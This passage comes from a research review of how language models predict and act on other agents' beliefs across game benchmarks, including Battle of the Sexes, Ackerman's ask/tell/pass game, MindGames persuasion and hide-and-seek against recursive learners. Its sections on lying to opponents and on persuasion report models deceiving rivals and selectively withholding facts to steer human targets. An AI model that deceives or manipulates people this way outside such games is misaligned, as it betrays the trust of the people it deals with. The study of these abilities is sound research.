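Riemer and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1's opposite pattern puzzling and wonder whether training a model to reason reduces its ability to predict. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek-R1 was repeating whatever had won. Against an opponent that always played the move that beats the model's previous one, DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.906 points a round and correctly predicted only 38.6% of the opponent's moves, while the lookup table lost 0.224 points a round. To beat this opponent, a player has to notice that its own last move determines the opponent's next one.

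### Asking for the prediction first

If a model predicts well but plays badly, an obvious remedy is to make it write down its prediction before it moves. Akata, Schulz and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025).

GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes against a partner who alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose the option worth more to it every time, so it matched its partner in five rounds and earned 50 points. A player who followed the pattern would have earned 85. The researchers reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the game as a story about a cooking competition, but GPT-4 still did not alternate. When they changed the payoffs so that the other option was worth more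 to GPT-4, it stuck to that one instead.

Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was shown the same match as an outside observer. So GPT-4 could predict the partner's choices in rounds 6, 8 and 10, but it gave up 7 points in each by sticking with its preferred option.

In the version the team calls *social chain-of-thought*, GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move and then choose its own based on that prediction. It now alternated from round 5 and matched its partner in eight of ten rounds. The improvement began in the same round that its predictions became correct.

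The effect carried over to games with people. In one experiment, 195 participants each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. They thought their opponent might be human, but it was always GPT-4. Participants who faced the version that predicted their move before choosing its own scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes (a regression coefficient of 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 1.15). Scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not clearly differ (0.10, from −0.31 to 0.51). That makes sense, because in a prisoner's dilemma of known length a selfish player should defect whatever they predict. When told that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

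The instruction may have revealed an ability that GPT-4 had not been using, or it may have supplied a step that GPT-4 could not take alone. The evidence for an unused ability is that the instruction contained no information about the partner. GPT-4 worked out the pattern itself and could choose the right reply once it had stated its prediction. On the other hand, GPT-4 normally had to answer at once, so choosing well required it to forecast the partner's move and find the best reply without writing anything down. Social chain-of-thought splits this into two easy questions and also hints that the partner's next move matters. If GPT-4 needs that hint every time, it has the parts of functional theory of mind but does not combine them unaided.

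As a control, the tester could help separate these explanations by inserting a wrong prediction into the prompt and presenting it as the model's own. If the model's move follows the wrong prediction, the model is at least responding to the prediction's content. If its play improves regardless, the improvement came from the extra writing or the hint about the partner.

Social chain-of-thought does not always help. When Riemer and colleagues tried it with Llama-3, regret in rock, paper, scissors fell from 0.444 to 0.256 points a round. But in the Battle of the Sexes, against a partner who always picked the same option, regret rose from 1.391 to 1.613. When the team obtained the predictions with the more accurate log-continuation method, regret rose to 3.437, about the same as for a player who always chose its favourite option. Those predictions were 88.9% correct, and following them would have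 given a regret of only 0.795. They were already in the prompt, so the model's failure was in using them.

Some newer models coordinate without this help. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents running on Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated Battle of the Sexes games. GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to coordinate. Coordination rates alone do not show whether Claude predicted its partner better or was just more willing to give way.

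### The same gap in stories

A similar gap appears when a model answers several questions about one story. Zhou, Madaan and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a test called Thinking for Doing, in which a model has to decide whom to help instead of saying what each character believes. GPT-4 tracked the characters' beliefs well but struggled to use them to choose the right action.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected stories like the earlier one about the shopper and the sour milk in *SimpleToM*. The model answers questions about what the character knows and will do, then reads what she did and judges whether it was reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the team kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all accepted as valid.

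The final version, from 2026, covers 21 models.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is far below chance, probably because it judged characters as though they knew the hidden facts, as with Llama-3.1-8B's low score earlier. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, made the same mistake more often than not. Some of the low scores might come from models taking the last question to be about whether buying spoiled food is ever a good idea. But people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did, so the wording probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

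Gu and colleagues also tried the mental-state reminder, which, like social chain-of-thought, puts the model's own earlier answer back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but still judged only 42.2% of cases correctly. Claude seems to have had the ability but not used it without the reminder, while GPT-4o seems to have also had trouble drawing the right conclusion.

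A general instruction to reason step by step helped much less. With it, GPT-4o predicted 62.8% of behaviours correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B did not improve (57.2%, down from 58.2%). In one story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying a toolbox that contains a venomous snake. GPT-4o carefully analysed the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that he had no way of knowing about the snake.

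The model still makes no move of its own in *SimpleToM*, so the paper tests only whether one answer informs another. This is a weaker requirement than functional theory of mind.

### Whether there is one belief to compare

Comparing a model's predictions with its moves assumes that both draw on a single view of its opponent. People roughly work this way, or at least we expect them to. Muchovej and colleagues tested the assumption directly in GPT-4o by asking it to reason in both directions.

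In the fruit task, GPT-4o had to predict whether a character would go to the nearby box or the distant basket, given her beliefs and desires. It also had to infer her beliefs and desires from her choice. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions to calculate what it should have inferred, and compared this with what it did infer. In a more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred and tested whether it would then predict the choice that the mental state was supposed to explain.

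A model with one consistent theory should score close to perfectly on both. GPT-4o did not, with either the fruit or the film screenings. Its inferences also carried over unevenly from one task to the other, with a correlation of 0.78 when it inferred beliefs, 0.39 when it inferred beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 when it inferred desires alone.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but their evidence shows only that the two don't agree perfectly. The lenient check also has an uneven baseline. Going to the distant basket makes sense only if the character believes that the box holds nothing but a fruit she dislikes, so the box is the right prediction in 85% of cases, and almost any inferred mental state is consistent with choosing it. A fairer measure would subtract the score a random guess would get.

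Another way to isolate the belief is to have the model watch a game instead of playing it. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that watches two players over 200 rounds of rock, paper, scissors and names each player's strategy from a catalogue of 19. The model sees at most the last 50 rounds. Its score is the percentage of rounds in which it names both strategies correctly, and random guessing would score about 0.3%.

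| Match-up | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two different mixtures | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A mixture against a player who counters the opponent's recent moves | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

The top score, by o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025, was close to the limit of what the evidence allowed. The rock-heavy player chose rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, but the catalogue also contained two players who chose rock half the time and the other moves one third and one sixth of the time. Fifty rounds are often too few to tell these three apart, and an observer who picked the most likely one would be right only about 60% of the time. The near-zero scores in the last row are a real failure to identify the players, because a strategy that reacts to the opponent can be detected only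 by tracking how each move follows from the one before.

Scoring a model's predictions as an observer avoids the ambiguity of a win rate, but it doesn't measure whether the model uses those predictions to choose its own moves. It also may not show how well the model predicts when it is a player, as GPT-4's two-round delay in the Battle of the Sexes suggests.

### Objections to the comparison

Asking for a prediction can change the play that the tester wants to measure, a long-standing concern in experimental economics. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found that asking people for their beliefs changed how they played a repeated guessing game, but only in the early rounds and only for players with strongly lopsided payoffs. Social chain-of-thought shows that the effect on a language model can be far larger, since asking GPT-4 for a prediction was enough to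 move it from sticking with one option to taking turns.

With a language model, unlike with a person, the tester can keep the prediction question from affecting the move by copying the conversation at the moment of decision. The tester asks for the move in one copy and the prediction in the other, then continues the game from the first copy.

This protects the move but strengthens the objection that the two answers come from separate prompts. A model might predict rock when asked to predict and never consider the opponent when asked to move. In that case, it formed the belief only because it was asked, and had no belief to use when it moved. The Mixtral results show how much the question matters, since the accuracy of its predictions ranged from 33.5% to 96.7% depending on the form of the request. It is safer to ask in several ways and conclude that a model fails to use its predictions only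 if the gap between prediction and move appears every time. Asking for the prediction straight after the move, in the same conversation, also helps, although a model may then state whatever prediction makes its move look sensible.

The form of the prediction also matters. Riemer and colleagues asked for a single move, which is enough against an opponent who never varies but not in Kuhn poker. When Opponent A bets into the model's Queen, his most likely card is the King, yet the best response is to call. A tester who asked only for the most likely card would wrongly conclude that the model should fold. The tester needs to ask for the probabilities and compute the best response from them.

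People also fail this test. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had participants play 14 two-person games with three possible moves per player and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's moves was. On average, participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with two thirds for someone choosing at random. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices, perhaps because people considered the opponent's incentives more carefully when asked to predict the opponent's move. In a 2004 version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker reported that asking for beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later choices, so asking probably did not cause the mismatch.

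People also show a gap between stated beliefs and moves, so a tester who wants to call it a defect in a model should have people play the same game. But the human participants played unfamiliar games, each only once. That is much harder than responding to an opponent who has played rock fifty times in a row, so their results don't excuse a model that loses to such an opponent.

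## Making the model act on what others know

When researchers ask a model for its prediction, the wording of the question can change the answer. Infants and apes cannot answer such questions, so psychologists test them in situations where the right choice depends on what somebody else knows, and score only the choice.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) describes several of these experiments. In one from 1999, a child looked for a hidden reward using hints from another character, and had to notice when that character could not know where the reward was. In another, the child helped an adult get a toy, for example by unlocking one of two boxes the adult was struggling to open. Researchers later adapted the helping task for great apes, and also had chimpanzees and children compete in games that depended on a rival's false belief.

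### Ask, tell or pass

In 2026, Ackerman turned this design into a game for language models, the 28-model test mentioned earlier in which thinking models copied parts of the scenario into their notes. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are the opposing team. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, each holding at most one object. Nobody can see into the containers, but players in the room notice whatever happens there. Players outside learn only who enters or leaves.

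At the end of each scenario, the referee announces which player must name the contents of which container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point, and the first team to reach 4 points wins. Before the answer, the model may take one action. It can ask any player what a container holds or tell any player what a container holds, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing. Messages are private, and players may lie.

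Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, and the referee announces that B will be asked what is in the bag. Without help, B will say "apple" and score nothing. Telling B about the ball loses half a point but earns a full one. If B had stayed, B would already know about the ball, and telling B would waste half a point.

The game has four conditions, each of which mixes two kinds of scenario that look alike but call for different actions.

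| Condition | One scenario | Right action | When another action is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | C puts an apple in the box and the model leaves. The model must name what is in the box. | Ask B, who is still in the room | The model stayed in the room: pass |
| Teammate's knowledge | B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D swaps it for a ball. B must name what is in the bag. | Tell B | B stayed in the room: pass |
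| True or false belief | C puts an orange in the bag. B leaves, then C leaves. B must name what is in the bag. | Pass, since B is right | Someone swapped the orange after B left: tell B |
| Teammate or opponent | C puts an apple in the bag and leaves. The model swaps it for a ball. C must name what is in the bag. | Pass, since C is wrong (the scoring also accepts a lie to C) | B has to answer and has a false belief: tell B |

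Passing is correct in half of the weighted trials of each condition, so a model that always passes scores 50%. In the two middle conditions, a model that always tells B also scores 50%.

The scoring in the first condition has a weakness, because a model that passes may be either ignoring its own lack of knowledge or making a reasonable bet. If B answers truthfully, asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Passing earns 1 point with probability *p*, the chance that the apple is still in the box. Asking is therefore better only if the model thinks the apple has probably gone, and the rules don't specify how often objects move.

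### Results for models and people

The ten human players succeeded in all four conditions. According to Ackerman, models older than GPT-5 failed all four without thinking, while newer ones reached human level at modelling other players. Without written reasoning, no model succeeded at the first condition, which was to recognise its own ignorance.

The scores of individual models, all without thinking, are less tidy than that.

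| Model | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 59.2% | 28.3% | 25.0% | 43.0% |

The results do not divide cleanly between older and newer models. GPT-4o, from 2024, did well at judging whether its teammate knew the answer. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, was close to chance at distinguishing true beliefs from false ones. It told B what was in the bag even when B had known before leaving and nothing had changed since. A model would do this if it had learned that people who leave the room need to be told things.

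The scores of exactly 50.0% in the first column suggest that these models passed every time. Children develop a comparable grasp of their own ignorance only after about age five, later than the other abilities in the game. With thinking on, some models matched people on this ability too. The thinking models that failed used the second person ("you leave the room") more often than those that succeeded, which more often wrote "I". However, models that repeatedly emphasized what "I know" also made mistakes.

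### Saying it and acting on it

Two control experiments show where the non-thinking models went wrong. In one, Ackerman kept the scenarios but asked a direct question, such as what B believes the bag contains. In the other, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and the models still had to choose an action. The averages below are for the stronger non-thinking models, seven in the first and last columns and six in the middle one.

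| Condition | Acting on the story | Answering a direct question | Acting on a list of who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 61.5% | 91.9% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| True or false belief | 64.3% | 99.7% | 97.4% |

The bottom row shows the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The models could name B's false belief almost every time, and they could choose well when given that belief, but they usually failed when they had to do both in one step without writing anything down. The 99.7% on the direct question is not strictly comparable, because that question covered only scenarios in which B's belief was false, but the difference is too large to be explained by this.

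The top row bears on the weak spot in the scoring. The direct question there was whether the model knew for certain what the container held, and the models got only 61.5% right even with no points at stake. A reasonable bet that the apple had stayed put therefore can't fully explain their passing. That bet may explain part of it, because the list that raised their score to 91.9% included a reminder that things can happen while a player is out of the room.

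The list did not help weaker models in the same way. For the seven weakest that were still available, the average for true and false beliefs rose from 42.9% to 50.2%, although they answered the direct question about B's belief correctly 78.6% of the time. These models also had trouble with the step from belief to action.

### More events or more changes of belief

A model could score well in this game by using a shortcut such as "tell B if something moved after B left". To look for signs that models keep track of what each player knows, Ackerman made the scenarios harder in two ways. One added events that don't change what anyone knows about the container in question, such as players moving a brick from the box to the basket and back when the question is about the bag. The other added changes in what players know or believe, which happen when somebody leaves, comes back, or misses a swap.

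Non-thinking models that did well at judging their teammate's knowledge and beliefs scored lower when there were extra changes of belief, but not when there were extra events. Thinking models showed the same pattern when they modelled other players, but not when they modelled themselves.

Accuracy alone could not have shown this. If the models were only struggling with longer text, both kinds of addition should hurt performance. If they had memorised answers to familiar stories, the number of belief changes should make little difference unless it made the stories less familiar. Memorisation is also less likely because a search of about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training data found few or no copies of the game's distinctive phrases.

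Ackerman reads the result as a sign of something like a limited working memory for other players' mental states, and calls the evidence suggestive. I think it is weaker than that, because the shortcut also becomes harder to apply when people go in and out several times. The effect also appears only in models that scored high enough for their scores to drop. Averaged over all 22 models run without thinking, scores for the teammate's knowledge were 68.1% in the basic scenarios, 70.2% with more events and 67.1% with few changes of belief.

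### Lying to opponents

Ackerman scored lying separately from the four conditions. When an opponent who knows the right answer has to give it, passing gives the other team a point. A player who lies loses half a point, but if the opponent believes the lie, the other team doesn't get its point. If the opponent would answer wrongly anyway, a lie gains nothing. So a player who lies only to well-informed opponents is using a model of what they know.

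Most non-thinking models did not lie when lying would have helped them, but thinking models readily did. In one scenario, the model had put an apple in the bag before C, an opponent, left the room. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to answer at once. When it reasoned step by step, it worked out that C would answer correctly and told C that the bag held a brick.

A model that doesn't lie may still understand its opponent. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman thinks may be an effect of character training. Listing what everyone knew raised the stronger non-thinking models' deception score only from 14.8% to 28.6%, so keeping track of beliefs was not their main obstacle. The lie is also a gamble, worth taking only if C is more than 50% likely to believe a message from the other team, and a careful C would ignore it.

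### When nothing points to knowledge

Ackerman's rules spell out who can see what, which gives the model a cue that knowledge matters. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that cue. In one of its stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog in a park. Deep in the bushes, the dog stops beside an injured person. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for the dog next or call for help for the injured person, whom he has not seen.

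The test has 500 such questions, each with two options, about stories that average 93 words. The researchers adapted the stories from human-written fiction with GPT-5's help, and human annotators checked them. People chose correctly 92% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model, scored 69%, Gemini 3 Pro 67%, GPT-5.4 61% and GPT-4o 49%.

Telling the models to pay attention to what the character knows raised their scores by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best reached 85%. Much of the failure therefore came from not treating that knowledge as relevant. Longer reasoning barely helped. GPT-5 scored 57% on its lowest reasoning setting and 58% on its highest. In Ackerman's game, a model that writes out the scenario also writes out the rules about who sees what, but in these stories a model can reason at length about the injured person without addressing whether Mark knows.

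The human figure comes from only two people answering 50 questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a difference as large as 92% against 69% is unlikely to be due to chance. In a harder task, spotting when a character in a longer story acts on something they could not have known, people scored 76% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 68%.

The title overstates the comparison with chimpanzees, none of which took this test. Yang and colleagues also assume that chimpanzees cannot track what others know, but Kaminski, Call and Tomasello concluded in 2008, from the competitive games mentioned above, that chimpanzees understand what others know but not what they believe.

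### Arranging what others see

A player can also use a model of someone's mind to change that person's beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* uses a setting like that of the Sally-Anne story but gives the language model a set of beliefs to bring about. Characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. Suppose the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The model can move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

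The researchers built 120 goals, some combining up to three of these demands, and set each in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Of the 600 resulting tasks, 440 involved a false belief. Forty people passed two practice tasks and then each did 15 tasks in a drag-and-drop version. For each task, the models also answered questions about a finished story in which the characters end up with the same beliefs.

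| Player | Brought about all the beliefs (false-belief tasks) | Answered all the questions about the matching story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The four strongest models rank in opposite orders on answering questions and on acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly and did worst of the four at acting. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because a model can answer questions one at a time but has to make all the beliefs hold at once when it acts. GPT-5 is the exception. It succeeded at 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong and failed 62 whose questions it got right, so its answers were weak evidence of what it could do.

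Claude 3 Haiku succeeded at about 88% of the tasks that involved only true beliefs, roughly the same as GPT-5 and people. A model can often give someone a true belief just by letting them watch. Only the false-belief tasks require it to work out what a character must not see, so on a test of true-belief tasks alone, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the group, would have scored about the same as GPT-5, the strongest.

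People's success rates also varied less across the five settings than those of any model that could do the false-belief tasks. The problem is the same whether it is set in a hospital or a hotel, so a model that does better in one is responding to something other than who saw what.

Small models do much worse when they have to convey information through movement and gaze. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested open models of up to about 15 billion parameters as characters who know where a reward is and must guide or mislead another character. Instructing the models to consider the other character's beliefs did not reliably change what they did.

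### Persuading a target that must be asked

In the tests described so far, the model could read off what everyone knew. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a persuasion task in which the model has to find this out. The task is called MindGames and is unrelated to the later MindGames Arena competition.

The persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target doesn't know four of them, and has its own likes and dislikes. The persuader may withhold facts but not invent them.

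Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target initially prefers C. The target values safety, speed and public trust. If the target learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it switches to A. If it also learns that B increases both speed and trust, it chooses B. The persuader must therefore reveal the first two facts and withhold the other two. Which facts to reveal or withhold depends on what the target values and already knows.

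The target is a program that always chooses the best proposal given what it has heard. It answers truthfully if the persuader asks about its knowledge or values, but volunteers nothing. The persuader sees both from the start in the *revealed* condition and has to ask about them in the *hidden* condition.

Two of the nine facts are necessary and two are ruinous, so a persuader who reveals six facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

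(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] ≈ 0.075

The first factor is the chance of never revealing a ruinous fact, and the bracket is the chance of revealing both necessary facts when no ruinous one is revealed. No other number of random disclosures does better. The researchers used a slightly higher baseline of 10%.

In the hidden condition, 124 people won 29% of their games, while the win rate of OpenAI's o1-preview was not reliably above the baseline. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. The 2026 follow-up repeated the test with o3 and then replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own.

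| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 could choose the right facts when it had the target's beliefs and values, but failed when it had to find them out. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 vs. 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 vs. 2.5), which often pushed the target to the wrong proposal.

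Variants of the hidden condition in the 2025 paper suggest that o1-preview had an ability it didn't use. It won 60% of games after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn. The non-reasoning models also asked more questions in these variants but won no more often, so they apparently could not use the answers. Each variant had only 20 games, so these percentages are rough.

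Human participants did no better when they could see the target's beliefs and values, which suggests that they struggled to choose what to reveal. Their 29% success rate is low for a baseline, and it averages together participants who never won and some who won every game. These results show that some people can do the task, but they don't show that people in general do it well.

o3's weakness largely didn't matter against human targets. It outperformed human persuaders in both conditions, though its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. When Moore and colleagues gave the program the facts that persuaders had disclosed in the hidden role-play games, o3's disclosures would have persuaded it only 2% of the time, and human persuaders' disclosures did no better. Human targets volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could go along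 with the persuader, while the program kept its first choice.

So a model can be persuasive without working out what its target believes, and a persuasion score can't be used to measure opponent modelling. These comparisons rest on small samples. The researchers dropped about half of the completed role-play games because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, and o3's 94% comes from 18 games.

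### What the scenarios give away

In Ackerman's game and in the room-moving tasks, the story describes every relevant event, and beliefs follow a fixed rule that whoever was in the room when something happened knows about it. A poker player gets no such account and has to judge from the betting what each opponent is likely to hold.

The other characters also have no habits to discover. B reasons the same way in every scenario, so a player who treats all teammates alike loses nothing. The tests can show that a model acts on what somebody knows, but not that it can learn how one opponent differs from another. The hidden condition of MindGames comes closest to testing this, since the persuader has to gather information and the targets differ, but the targets still answer direct questions completely and honestly.

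A small change to Ackerman's game would require the model to infer what B knows from B's behaviour. The scenario could leave out whether B was in the room, and show the model only that B had spent half a point to ask C what was in the bag. A player who already knew would not have asked, so the model could conclude that B was unsure. If B came from a pool in which some players ask only when they have to and others ask out of habit, asking would not always mean that B was unsure, and the model would need B's past behaviour to tell which kind of player B was.

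## Withholding, supplying and scrambling information about the opponent

Giving a model the correct belief about its opponent helps to show whether it plays badly because it misjudges the opponent or because it chooses the wrong move. The tester has to know that belief exactly, which nobody can do with a human opponent, but a programmed opponent stores its expectations and the probability of each possible next move as numbers.

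The evidence also has to stay the same. In a live match, the model's moves affect what the opponent does next, so two versions of a model soon see different histories. To avoid this, the tester can record a match up to some round and show the model the same record several times, changing only the extra information given with it.

### Opponents with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues built their October 2026 hide-and-seek benchmark around this idea. A language model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against each opponent. A player scores 1 or −1 in each round, so a match score lies between −50 and 50, and a player who flips a coin averages 0.

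Three of the opponents follow simple rules. The *biased random* player favours one place by a fixed amount. The *Q-learning* player keeps a running estimate of what each place has earned and prefers the one with the higher estimate. The *win-stay/lose-shift* player repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss.

The other three are recursive learners of order 0, 1 and 2, which Xie and colleagues ran with tomsup, a free Python package for simulating such players. The design goes back to *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), in which 26 people played 60-round games against similar programs. On average, participants won 1.79 more rounds than they lost when they thought they were playing hide-and-seek against each other, but lost 1.28 more than they won when the same programs were presented as slot machines.

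The margins are small, about 51.5% of rounds against 48.9%. Everyone played the hide-and-seek version first, so tiredness may have contributed. But tiredness should also have lowered scores against a biased random player, and those did not differ between the two versions. The largest difference was against the order-1 learner. The description of the game can determine whether a player models the opponent at all, so testers need to keep it constant when they change other information.

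Hide-and-seek suits this kind of test. It distinguishes between these learners much better than cooperative games such as the Battle of the Sexes do, according to the documentation of VBA, a toolbox for fitting the learners to data.

### How a recursive opponent learns

The order-0 learner treats the other player's choices as flips of a coin whose bias may drift. It keeps an estimate *m* of the log-odds that the other player will pick the first place, and a variance *v* that measures its uncertainty. The equations below follow *Reading Other Minds*, a textbook chapter on these models.

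new *v* = 1 / [ 1/(*v* + *w*) + *s*(*m*)(1 − *s*(*m*)) ]

new *m* = *m* + new *v* × (*c* − *s*(*m*))

Here *s* is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and *c* is 1 if the other player just picked the first place and 0 if not. The setting *w* is how quickly the learner expects the other player's habits to change. When the learner makes its prediction, it pulls the estimate towards one half to allow for its uncertainty:

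prediction = *s*( *m* / √(1 + 0.36*v*) )

Suppose the learner starts with *m* = 0 and *v* = 1, with *w* at its usual setting of 0.135. If the other player picks the first place in round 1, *m* rises to 0.44 and the prediction to 60%. If they pick it again, the prediction rises to 66%.

The learner chooses partly at random, but picks the better place more often when that place's expected advantage is larger. With payoffs of 1 and −1 and the usual setting for this randomness, an order-0 seeker who predicts the first place with 60% confidence looks there 74% of the time.

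The order-1 learner assumes that the other player is an order-0 learner. Suppose it is hiding and chose the first place in round 1. It applies the order-0 equations to its own move and calculates that the seeker is now 60% confident that it will hide there again, and will look there 74% of the time. So it hides in the second place 93% of the time. This calculation assumes that the order-1 learner knows how fast the seeker learns and how consistently the seeker picks the better place. In practice it has to estimate both during the match.

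The order-2 learner considers that its opponent may be order-0 or order-1. It makes a prediction for each case and gives more weight to the case whose predictions have been more accurate so far.

These programs quickly become complicated. Xie and colleagues needed 2 numbers to describe the state of the order-0 learner, 13 for order 1 and 37 for order 2. They also constructed pairs of states in which a learner showed the same probability now but would update differently after the next move, so knowing an opponent's current belief is not enough to predict its later beliefs.

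### Scoring a forecast

In each round, a model could try to estimate *q*, the probability that a recursive opponent picks the first place, and *b*, the probability the opponent assigns to the model picking the first place. The decision function listed in tomsup's *k-ToM Functions* returns both. In the order-1 example, *q* is 0.07 and *b* is 0.74.

Squared error is the average of (forecast − *q*)². The *Brier score* is the same calculation with the opponent's actual move, 1 or 0, in place of *q*. The two are closely related:

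expected Brier score = (forecast − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecast has a squared error of 0 against *q* but an expected Brier score of 0.21, because the Brier score compares the forecast with individual moves, which are random. Squared error against *q* avoids this randomness but requires knowing *q*, and therefore a programmed opponent. The Brier score also works against people.

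In this game, choosing the wrong place gives an average regret of 4 × |*q* − ½| points, so a mistake loses many points only when the opponent is predictable.

Xie and colleagues compare every forecast with two baselines. The *constant* baseline is always one half. The *frequency* baseline counts past moves and adds one to the count for each place, so that it doesn't start with an extreme forecast. A model that scores worse than the constant baseline would have done better to ignore the history.

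Its forecasts may still contain information, because an overconfident forecaster can lose to the constant even when it is usually on the right side of one half. If *q* is 0.7, a forecast of 1 is on the right side but has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of one half.

The constant is also much harder to beat for *b* than for *q*. Its error in the main tests was about 0.059 for *q* and 0.013 for *b*, which means the opponents' move probabilities were typically 24 percentage points from one half, but their beliefs were only 11.

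### Better play with poor beliefs

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of seven open models in one series, did well against a simple opponent and badly against a recursive one. It scored 48 out of 50 in every match against win-stay/lose-shift in one set of games. Against the order-2 learner it averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, worse than the 3-billion-parameter version (−4.9 and −11.1).

Xie and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 9,600 decisions from matches against the six opponents. The training label was the best reply to the move the opponent actually made. Besides the gain as seeker described earlier, its score as hider against the order-2 learner rose from −14.4 to −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, which was not a training opponent, it scored 1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

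Its estimates of the opponent remained poor. The squared error of 0.131 mentioned earlier, from the version that learned to write out its steps, was down from 0.168 before training but still far worse than the constant's. Part of this error may come from the method. Instead of asking for a percentage, the researchers calculated the forecast from the model's relative confidence in answering "0" or "1", which penalises a model that is sure of its answer. But they did ask for *b* as a decimal, and the model was still worse than the constant, with an error of 0.016 against 0.011. Both results come from six matches of ten rounds.

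Asking a model to spell out its reasoning did not affect play consistently either. One format required the model to state the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against the order-2 learner by 9.0 points a match (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1), but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score against win-stay/lose-shift by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider.

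The written steps show one way this can go wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had named as best. But as seeker, it named the place where it predicted the hider would be in only 394 of 1,000 rounds, although a seeker should always choose that place. As hider, it named the correct reply to its prediction in 959 of 1,000. It apparently tended to avoid the predicted place in both roles.

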